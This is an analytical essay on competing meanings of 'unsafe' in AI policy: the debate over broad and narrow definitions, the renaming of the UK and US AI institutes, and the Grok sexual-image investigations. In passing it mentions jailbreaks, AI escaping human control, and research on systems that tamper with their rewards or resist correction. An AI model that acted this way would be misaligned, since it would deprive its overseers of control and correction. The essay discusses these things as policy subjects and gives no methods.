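# What "unsafe" means in AI policy: harmful outputs, censorship and decisions made by a few companies

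## The word "unsafe" and the people who use it

In AI policy, calling a system "unsafe" usually means that it threatens somebody and that its maker or a government should act. People disagree about what the threat is. Some mean that AI models produce harmful material or help people do harm. Others mean that the rules against such harm censor or slant what models tell people. Still others object that a few private companies make decisions that affect everyone without being accountable to anyone. Legislators now write laws in the name of AI safety, and what those laws require depends on which meaning the legislators choose.

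Suppose a company releases a new model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The company trains it to refuse some sensitive requests and gives full access only to customers it has picked. A woman who defends a hospital's computer network calls the release unsafe because, in her tests, the model wrote working code for breaking into patient records. A voter calls it unsafe because the model refused to give him the best arguments on each side of a ballot measure. A member of parliament calls it unsafe because the company's executives alone chose the customers, and nobody outside the company can see their criteria or appeal their decisions.

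They could all be right about the facts, but addressing one complaint can make another worse. Stricter refusals might reassure the hospital and annoy the voter further. Limiting the tool to fewer customers would keep it from more attackers but leave even more to the executives' discretion.

### How developers build and restrict a model

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, which can be text, images, code or instructions. Many models now also take actions through tools or computer access, such as running a program or sending an email. A model's weights are the numbers inside it that determine how it responds, and training means adjusting them.

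The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, divides AI development into stages. Developers first gather examples from across the internet and clean them, and can remove harmful content or dangerous knowledge as they do so. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Finally, developers combine the model with other software, which may include a filter that blocks harmful requests and answers.

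The rating method works the same way for any subject. A model learns to refuse to give instructions for making weapons when raters mark them down, and it would also learn to refuse political argument if raters marked that down.

Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse, filter or limit requests that someone, usually the developer, judges dangerous. Bengio and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any measure meant to stop an AI system causing harm. Users can sometimes "jailbreak" a model by writing prompts designed to get past its safeguards.

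A frontier model is one of the most capable of its day. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to an international meeting it hosted that November, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Under this definition, a model can stop being "frontier" without changing, because newer models surpass it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned before the meeting that there was no agreed way to tell whether a model was "frontier". Cost is a cruder test. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which only a few companies, the frontier developers, can afford.

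A developer can keep a model's weights on its own computers and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface. It can then watch for misuse, change the safeguards or cut a customer off. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can download, run and alter the open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. Matt Clifford, the British prime minister's representative for the 2023 meeting, described this dispute to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Supporters of open release say that people should know how powerful systems work and be able to adapt them, rather than leave them to a few American companies. Opponents reply that publishing a dangerous capability spreads it irreversibly. Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends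 Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 review. Publishing the weights would have met much of the member of parliament's objection to the imagined company, but it would have given the hospital much more reason to complain.

People who seem to disagree about safety often agree that a hazard exists but disagree about the size of the risk. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The model's ability to break into patient records is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on how many attackers can reach the model, whether the hospital has fixed the flaw and how much harm a theft would do.

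The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. A one-in-ten chance each year of losing $10 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion both come to an expected loss of $1 million a year. Many people would still worry more about the larger loss, because it may leave nobody able to repair the damage. Laws on catastrophic risk reflect that worry by singling out events above a stated number of deaths or amount of damage.

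The risk a new model adds also depends on what attackers could do without it. The ability it adds is called uplift. If attackers already had a free tool that did the same job, the model would give them little uplift and add almost no risk, though the hazard would be just as real.

### Four questions to put to any definition

Each use of "unsafe" carries an answer, often an unspoken one, to four questions. What is the source of the harm? Who suffers it? Who judges that it is harm? What remedy follows? The imagined release gives these answers:

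| | Hospital's network defender | Voter | Member of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | Attackers using the model's abilities | The safeguards, or the training behind them | The company's sole control over access |
| Who suffers it | The hospital and its patients | People who use the model to inform themselves | Anyone the decision affects, including people who never use the model |
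| Who judges | Criminal law already forbids the break-in | Disputed between users, the company and the state | Disputed between the company, regulators, courts and legislatures |
| Remedy | Refusals, filters, restricted release | Fewer refusals, published rules, a choice of models | Outside oversight, a right of appeal, wider access |

Who suffers matters even when the harm under discussion is the end of humanity. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made this point around the time of the 2023 meeting when she asked whether explicit deepfakes from an abusive partner are not "existential" for the woman they threaten. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads her remark as challenging the meeting's agenda by asking whom safety is for.

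The cases are easier to tell apart by asking who judges them. Hardly anyone defends the theft of patient records, so people argue about its probability and cost. But whether a refusal amounts to political slant is itself politically disputed, and whoever decides gains some power over what the model tells people.

### Who uses the word, and for what

Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", meaning something that different groups can work on together while understanding it differently. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compares it to "election integrity", which everybody supports but whose meaning depends on who is speaking.

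The people at one end, whom critics and some journalists call "doomers", fear that an AI more capable than humans will escape human control and kill everyone. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told KPBS (2025) that time to prevent this is running out. Some in this camp want an immediate halt to work on superintelligent AI and are seeking a mass audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million. These figures don't show whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

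Some frontier developers share part of the fear and build the technology anyway. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10% to 25%. He added that otherwise things will go "really, really great". For these developers, "unsafe" describes a model that lacks adequate testing and safeguards, which they can remedy while staying in business.

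Accelerationists want AI built quickly and see the safety rules as the danger. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized. It's worse than that* (2023) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen warned that regulation could create a "cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors" and rejected imposing "niche morality" on models. The first complaint is about concentrated power and the second is about censorship, and Andreessen directed both at the people who talk most about safety.

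Civil-rights advocates and many academic researchers look first at harm that has already happened. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2023 that focusing only on future systems would ignore overwhelming evidence about current ones. Axios reported that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li counted misinformation, lost jobs, bias and invasions of privacy among AI's "catastrophic risks to society", borrowing the vocabulary of people who focus on future systems.

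A newer group cares more about who owns AI models than about what the models do. The writer Jasmine Sun, whom the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed in June 2026, calls them "AI populists". They see AI as the latest case of corporate elites gathering power at everyone else's expense, and in the United States they have mostly protested and voted against data centres. A few people have turned to violence. Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and someone shot at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre.

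This map is rougher than it looks. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, take apart an earlier and simpler one, on which an "ethics" camp worried about present harms and an "alignment" camp about future ones; they call the split a false binary and list real similarities between the two. Party labels are no better a guide. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, points out that Steve Bannon, the right-wing strategist, and Elizabeth Warren, the Democratic senator, ended up on the same side of an AI bill. (Justen discloses working for a journalism centre with money from Coefficient Giving, a funder that is itself a major player in these disputes.)

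### From the Blueprint to the disputes of 2026

"AI safety" used to refer to practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*. The first big US policy document of the current period, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, stayed close to that sense. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released it on October 4, 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared. The first of its five non-binding principles is "You should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems." The other four cover discrimination by algorithms, data privacy, notice and explanation, and the option of turning to a human.

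The Office included any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, however advanced the system was. The harms that Alondra Nelson, a senior official at the Office, described at the launch came from fairly ordinary software. In *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering on Technology* (2022), she spoke of parents arrested after facial recognition misidentified them, and of patients denied an organ transplant because of a biased algorithm. The Office wanted such systems to be tested before release, monitored afterwards and evaluated independently, with a real option of not deploying a system or withdrawing it.

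The Blueprint was written mainly with discrimination in mind, but it also addresses some of the other complainants' concerns. It lists freedom of speech among the liberties to be protected, and its fifth principle would let people contest an automated decision before a human. It has no principle on who may build or withhold the most powerful models.

A year later the emphasis had changed. Before its summit at Bletchley Park on November 1–2, 2023, the UK government acknowledged that AI safety had no universally agreed definition. It then narrowed the agenda to misuse, such as biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation mainly to other international and domestic processes. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending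 the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

Even the organisers did not keep to the narrower meaning for long. On November 8 the chair of the Commons committee asked Clifford how the summit had defined safety. Clifford named concerns about who can access powerful capabilities and whether systems act as their users intend. When the chair pressed the point a few questions later, Clifford agreed that unacceptable bias in an AI "is a safety risk" too.

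California legislators used the catastrophic sense of "unsafe" in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which covered models that might cause mass casualties or very large financial damage. Wang compared the bill with the Blueprint to show how far the two had diverged, since a model could satisfy either and fail the other. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

In 2025 using the word became politically risky in some capitals. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, and in July President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal agencies. That October David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader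 AI safety concerns*, thought the accusation suited Anthropic's rivals and judged, from long experience of how companies talk, that Clark and Amodei meant what they said. But a rule can still favour the companies best able to comply with it, even when its backers sincerely believe in it.

Two further disputes between Anthropic and the US government followed in 2026. Bengio and colleagues limited the February 2026 edition of their report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered, and left those subjects to other bodies, including a new United Nations panel. In late September, representatives of the European Union and 20 countries backed a non-binding declaration that AI should stay under human direction and control. The United States and China, which had both signed the Bletchley declaration,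 did not sign this one.

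## Broad and narrow definitions of AI safety

The 2026 international review leaves bias and privacy to other bodies, and researchers disagree about whether such subjects belong to AI safety. A broad definition of AI safety covers every kind of harm that AI does. Narrower definitions cover only certain harms, usually the largest or most physical ones. The choice of definition influences which research gets funded, which experts ministers consult and what a government institute tests.

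### The Safety Conception

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a very broad definition, which they call the Safety Conception. Under this definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. The size of the harm doesn't matter, so a project on biased lending software qualifies on the same terms as one on biological weapons.

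They expect that many safety researchers would accept this definition if they heard it, but they complain that the field acts on a different one. They distinguish the concept people think they are using from the one that determines what they apply the term to. Their evidence about the second comes mostly from how researchers and organisations describe their own work. In 2021, for example, researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined their field "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", meaning rare but catastrophic ones. The stated main reason for the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers publish, is that powerful AI with the wrong goals may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. Other researchers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which leaves out work that uses no engineering methods, such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent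 machines would tend to seek power.

These quotations show how some prominent people talk. They don't show how most researchers spend their time.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety would be best. They think it should both explain why the field's central projects belong together and help reduce the harm AI does.

On the explanatory purpose, they start with how varied the central projects are. Some researchers write philosophy about power-seeking machines and others write software that detects abnormal inputs, but they all aim to prevent harm. A definition based on future catastrophes can't explain the grouping, because most of the technical work consists of experiments on existing models and would be just as useful against smaller harms. Such a definition also hides common causes. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of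 the text it learned from. A definition wider than one based on preventing harm would include projects without that aim, and the projects it covered would have nothing in common.

To compare the definitions in practice, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects and chooses advisers purely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. The second considers only future catastrophes, and the third only engineering. The two restricted communities rule out some worthwhile projects before weighing them, so they should prevent less harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a focus on future catastrophes forces people who study current models to claim that their results will apply to future models. The people most willing to claim this are already convinced that catastrophe is the main problem. Companies can also talk about remote dangers while resisting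 rules on present ones.

The obvious worry is that work on catastrophes would lose out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. If it prevents more harm than other work, the broad community will still put it at the top. (They suspect that it doesn't.)

This argument is weaker in practice than it looks. The broad community does better because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that it ranks projects by their real merit. Actual funders would have to compare a measurable reduction in biased lending with a tiny change in the probability of extinction, and experts' estimates of that probability differ by more than a factor of ten. Funders might well favour whatever they can measure, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that work on existing systems is much easier to assess. A narrow field can protect research whose benefits nobody can measure yet, much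 as a ring-fenced budget does. Whether that protection is worthwhile depends on how likely catastrophe is, and defining AI safety one way or the other can't settle that.

They list "private concentration of power and resources" among the subjects that clearly belong to AI safety but that researchers often treat as marginal. Yet they also say that questions about power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. Both statements can be true if the complaint about who controls AI has two parts. If the company in the earlier example uses its control over the flaw-finding model to overcharge hospitals, that is a harm, and work to prevent it is safety work. If the company instead picks its customers wisely and nobody gets hurt, the member of parliament can still object that nobody gave its executives the right to pick, and the Safety Conception doesn't cover that objection.

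This very broad definition handles the voter's complaint only slightly better. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that safety work largely assumes that an outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure it. But people dispute whether a refusal slants a voter's picture of a ballot measure. So even a definition this broad fully covers only the complaint of the hospital's network defender.

### The case for keeping the term narrow

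Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than a decade, argued the opposite in comments to Albergotti (2024) for *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*. He wanted one name for "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for ensuring that banks' AI systems lend fairly. He said that these are different risks and that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, gave similar advice: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes."

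Albergotti agreed and compared AI safety with safety at work. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration protects workers from physical harm, and nobody asks it to also prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. Albergotti argued that no single agency or profession can handle every effect of AI, and that the people who keep criminals from making bioweapons probably shouldn't also decide how ethnically diverse an image generator's pictures should be.

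This is a good argument about agencies and expertise, but it works less well for technical methods, because the same kind of filter may block both bomb-making instructions and hate speech. A government could accept Harding and Kirk-Giannini's point about common causes and still give the two problems to different offices.

Critics of each definition also worried that it would lose the field political support. In March 2024 a committee that advises the White House on AI discussed what "AI safety" should include. One attendee told Albergotti that a wide definition mixes inherently political issues, such as content moderation, with less divisive ones, such as bioweapons. Conservatives might then come to equate the term with "woke AI". The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh wrote in Tech Policy Press that a narrow focus on extinction can make practical lawmakers wary because it sounds like science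 fiction.

The two sides also disagree about the term's history. Yudkowsky guessed that bias researchers were widening it to stop work on preventing extinction, but he offered no evidence of that motive. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Blueprint, answered that foundational safety work in universities and technology companies had always been broad, and that the British government had tried to narrow it. According to Albergotti, a small group had used "AI safety" to refer to catastrophic risks for most of the preceding decade, while people who worked on bias and surveillance considered their fields separate.

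### A count of the research

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) systematically reviewed research on AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large academic databases for papers that combined a term for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, which closed on November 1, 2023, yielded 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. They discarded papers that weren't mainly about AI, that didn't clearly give the need for safe AI as a motive, or that applied only to one specialised use. They then read and labelled the remaining 383 and sorted them by the kind of risk each addressed.

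Of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's eight kinds of risk, the most common was "noise and outliers", which covers models that fail when their data are mislabelled, corrupted or unusual. The second most common was a lack of monitoring, which includes privacy violations and models whose workings nobody can inspect. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which includes work on systems that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, along with the papers that discuss existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that the published record doesn't support equating AI safety with preventing extinction, but they add that existential risk still deserves research and debate.

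But their method favoured that conclusion. Much of the argument about extinction is in company research, unreviewed papers and online forums, most of which they left out, as they acknowledge. Searching for "robust" also brings in many ordinary statistics papers. Someone who builds a classifier that tolerates mislabelled data may never have thought of it as AI safety, and the filter for motive probably removed only some of these papers. The review shows that plenty of research serves safety in the broad sense. It doesn't settle whether Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right that leading organisations use the term more narrowly, because a field's best-known members may talk about extinction even if most of its papers are about problems like noisy data.

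The eight kinds of risk it found are also mostly technical. None of them is about who controls a model or whether its answers lean to one political side.

### Concept creep

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam used the term "concept creep" for the way words about harm expand in meaning. A word creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of things, and vertically when they apply it to milder ones. "Bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. It crept horizontally to cover adults at work and messages online, and vertically to cover acts that are unintentional or happen only once.

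In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that the meaning of "safety" has also broadened. They start from safety science, the discipline behind standards for cars, aircraft and power stations. In that field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, and harm to health has mainly meant death, injury and severe psychological damage.

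By this standard, they find horizontal creep towards systemic injustice, such as discrimination built into hiring or the erosion of democratic institutions, and vertical creep towards milder effects on mental wellbeing, such as anxiety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. As evidence of vertical creep, they cite the European Union's AI Act, which bans some manipulative systems that are likely to cause psychological harm.

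Fearnley and Habli also count existential risk as horizontal creep. This is awkward for Yudkowsky because, from a safety engineer's point of view, the people who complain that others have stretched the word "safety" had already stretched it themselves. Fearnley and Habli explain that the fear extends to the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value. That reason fits a future in which people survive without control better than it fits extinction, since extinction would kill everyone and death is the most traditional safety harm. The new element in extinction is the cause, a machine pursuing its own goals.

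The result also depends on the starting point, since work on bias is creep relative to Yudkowsky's usage, while hardly anything has crept relative to Nelson's. Fearnley and Habli cite passages from papers and policy documents but don't measure how usage changed year by year, so their account is better evidence of how broad the word has become than of how its meaning broadened.

They decline to say whether the spread is good or bad overall. One benefit is that a wide view lets people see how different harms interact. It also requires developers to be more specific in their safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Developers have to specify which harms the case covers and for whom they have reduced them. The drawbacks include quarrels within the field and the risk that "safety" may end up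 meaning too little. After the Bletchley summit, John Tasioulas, who directed an AI ethics institute at Oxford, complained that its declaration stretched safety to "Pretty much all values under the sun". A vague word also makes it easier for companies to present general improvements in a model as progress on safety.

*Risk of What?* (2025) proposes a middle position, that safety should include non-physical harms but not systemic ones. A chatbot that drives a user to despair would be unsafe, while an industry's use of software that entrenches discrimination would be a problem for another field. This definition is easier to apply than one that includes all harm, but the same software can fall on both sides of the line, since systemic discrimination consists of many individual people losing jobs and loans.

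### Safety and security

Governments that wanted a narrower word than "safety" have tended to choose "security", and there are two ways to tell them apart.

Engineers usually distinguish safety from security by intent. Safety deals with accidents and security deals with adversaries, and a defence against one may be useless against the other. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation to see whether anything changed. An eavesdropper who alters the message on purpose can recalculate the checksum too, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to protect against her. On this view, the attack on the hospital is a security problem, while extinction caused by a misaligned AI is a safety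 problem because nobody intends it.

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, asks instead whose standard a system has to meet. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and society's current values determine what is tolerable. Computer scientists commonly define security by a policy, written by the system's owner, that divides the system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones. A breach is any entry into an unauthorised state.

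Suppose the company in the earlier example allows only approved customers to use its flaw-finding model. An approved customer's careless employee uses the model and exposes patient records. Security hasn't failed, because nobody broke the company's rules. Whether patients should have to accept this risk is a question about safety, which the company's policy can't settle.

Singhal draws two further contrasts between safety and security. Safety is a property of the whole system, including its users and foreseeable misuse, while a security policy often covers one component. Safety work can also stop, at least for a time, once the remaining risk is one that society tolerates, whereas security work against an attacker who keeps adapting has to continue.

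Singhal criticizes frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commits to particular safeguards once a model crosses one. By Singhal's definitions, these frameworks provide security rather than safety, because the developer writes the thresholds and judges whether the safeguards suffice. Meta, for instance, commits to go ahead only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta decides what is acceptable. Singhal grants that such measures can still make people safer, since keeping a model away from dangerous tools lowers risk no matter who wrote the rule.

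The contrast is less sharp when the owner of the policy answers to the public. If a parliament set the thresholds after open debate, the policy might fairly reflect the risk that society tolerates. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) say in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that no society has yet settled on a figure for the risk it will tolerate from AI. They compare AI with nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in everyday life. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should measure risks, and representatives and regulators should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety groups of taking over that decision.

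Starr's approach requires an estimate of how often a system will kill someone, and nobody can yet produce a credible one for a general-purpose model that millions of people use in unforeseen ways. This uncertainty is a reason to be modest about any numerical threshold, but it doesn't justify letting the companies choose it.

### Britain's institute becomes a security institute

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which the UK government published in November 2023, set out the institute's original remit. The remit included both safety and security, and early tests were likely to cover four areas: help for malicious users (for example with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons), the strength of models' safeguards, loss of control, and "societal impacts". The last of these included psychological effects, privacy, democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. In her foreword,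 Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, warned that AI could concentrate "unaccountable power into the hands of a few", although none of the four areas dealt with that directly. The institute later wrote in a progress report that it had hired an Oxford neuroscientist, Chris Summerfield, to lead its work on societal impacts.

Peter Kyle, who succeeded Donelan after Labour took office, announced the name change in Munich on February 14, 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would gain a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work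 "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start.

Kyle gave more reasons ten days later. In a written statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), he said that the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work didn't centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". In a letter to the chair of the Commons technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the change met public expectations of such a body. Other parts of his department would deal with bias, through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on checking AI systems before organisations adopt them.

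Critics thought more was going on. Fortune (2025) said Kyle's remarks echoed the Trump administration's impatience with caution about AI. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned".

The claim that nothing would change is only partly right. Tests for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control were in the plan from the beginning, and Kyle kept them. He told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. But the founding plan also named bias and discrimination, which the government dropped from the institute's focus. Freedom of speech had never been among the four areas. Ministers ruled it out along with bias, probably to reassure people who see work on bias as a form of censorship.

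The work since then fits the ministers' description fairly well, with some exceptions. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes the first grants under the new name, which offered researchers up to £200,000 for projects on protecting critical industries, preventing misuse and keeping capable systems under human control. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute published a report on how hard it may become to oversee AI systems. It has also tested new models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. One exception is a partnership with Microsoft, also announced in May 2026, which covers "societal resilience".

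"Security" is an imperfect name for this programme. By Lin and colleagues' test, the institute still does a good deal of safety work, because a model can slip out of control without a human attacker. Singhal treats the new name as an open admission that governments have moved from safety to security in the other sense, too. But the institute doesn't enforce a policy on anyone, and it never judged what risk society should tolerate. The government said in 2023 that the institute's tests would not certify any system as safe and that the institute would not be responsible for release decisions. It measured dangers under both names, but Kyle changed the list of dangers.

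### America drops the word

The US institute's early mandate was wide as well. Albergotti reported in 2024 that it ran from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His reasons, given in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), were more combative than Kyle's. Lutnick complained that national security had long been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations", and he promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He gave no example of censorship by the institute. His complaint is also odd because he kept national security as the centre's main reason for testing models.

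The centre's tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, testing for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and examining foreign systems for hidden weaknesses and covert behaviour. It is also meant to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which would have been a strange task for a safety institute.

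Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". The task list partly supports both views. It keeps testing for weapons and cyberattacks, still by voluntary agreement, but also makes the centre an advocate for the industry whose products it tests.

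The attendee who worried in 2024 that a wide definition would make AI safety look like "woke AI" could cite Lutnick's remark about censorship. The remark doesn't prove that the definition led to the institute's renaming, since a new administration hostile to regulation might have renamed it anyway. People who wanted the narrow, catastrophic meaning didn't get it either. Kyle kept loss of control on his institute's agenda, but it isn't on Lutnick's list. Both of the risks that Yudkowsky wanted to keep apart, extinction and a bank's biased lending, are missing from it. Extinction is hard to demonstrate in advance, and biased lending, though easy to demonstrate, doesn't threaten national security.

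## Unsafe because of what a model produces

Both renamed institutes still test whether AI models help people build weapons or break into computers. Those tests use the most familiar meaning of "unsafe", the one the hospital's network defender had in mind. In this sense, a model is unsafe to the extent that its outputs, in realistic use, harm somebody directly or make somebody better able to do harm. Realistic use includes attempts to get past the safeguards.

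Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe safety evaluation as assessing how far a system can produce harmful outputs, such as hate speech and instructions for making dangerous chemicals. This definition leaves out some harms on the lists they survey, such as environmental damage from the energy used in training, because those harms don't come from the model's outputs. It also combines two problems that need different evidence and remedies.

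### Content harm and uplift

Content harm comes directly from the material a model produces. A fake nude picture of a woman humiliates her as soon as her colleagues see it, and a chatbot's encouragement can push a suicidal teenager closer to suicide. The victim is usually the person depicted or the user.

Uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a model gives someone, leads to harm less directly. If a model prints instructions for growing a dangerous virus, people are hurt only if someone later follows the instructions successfully, and the victims had no part in the conversation.

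A court can examine a fake picture directly, but to demonstrate uplift, the extra help a model gives an attacker, researchers have to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't, using a harmless stand-in for the real attack. Uplift is smaller when the same help is available elsewhere, but a woman whose fake picture is circulating is harmed no less because other software could have made it.

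The remedies differ because content harm usually involves many separate injuries, while uplift could contribute to a single enormous disaster. A site can take a picture down, a prosecutor can charge the person who requested it, and a court can award damages. These measures would help little after an epidemic, so the remedies for uplift have to work beforehand, through refusals, limits on who gets access, or a decision not to publish the weights.

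Some cases are both. A blackmailer who threatens to publish a fake nude is using harmful content as a tool. And content harm can depend on facts that nobody can see in the content. In January 2026 Elon Musk wrote that his companies' chatbot, Grok, was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones, in a post that Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, reproduces. Two such pictures could look equally realistic, and only one of them would have a victim. A filter that examines nothing but the picture can't tell them apart. (British law removes the problem for children. It is a crime to possess a sexual image of anyone under 18, whether or not a camera took it.)

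### Sexual images made with Grok

The largest dispute over harmful content so far began in late 2025, when the social network X added an image editor powered by Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Popular AI explains that a stranger could take an ordinary photo from someone's post, sexualise it and share the result on the same site. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that users needed only a picture and a few words to make Grok undress children in images. She gives a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, which is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

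Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on January 5, 2026, and opened a formal investigation a week later. The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26. Its press release, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), says it will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service.

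British law left a gap for images made by chatbots. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers services where users share material with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. An image that a chatbot makes for one user, without searching the internet, is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic or other users of the chatbot can see it. Even for pornographic images, the Act requires only age checks. So Ofcom could investigate X for letting the pictures spread, but it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app. Parliament had already closed part of the gap by making it a crime, from February 6, for anyone to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one.

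The British investigation is still open. On October 14, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a separate fault that had let some unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom has made no findings yet, but it could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The Commission hadn't decided its case by early December either, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed the new ban or only had to enforce the law it had. She points out that X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service without assessing Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". The EU's Digital Services Act already required X to look for such risks, so her complaint is fair in the EU. It is weaker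 in Britain, where existing law didn't let Ofcom investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone app.

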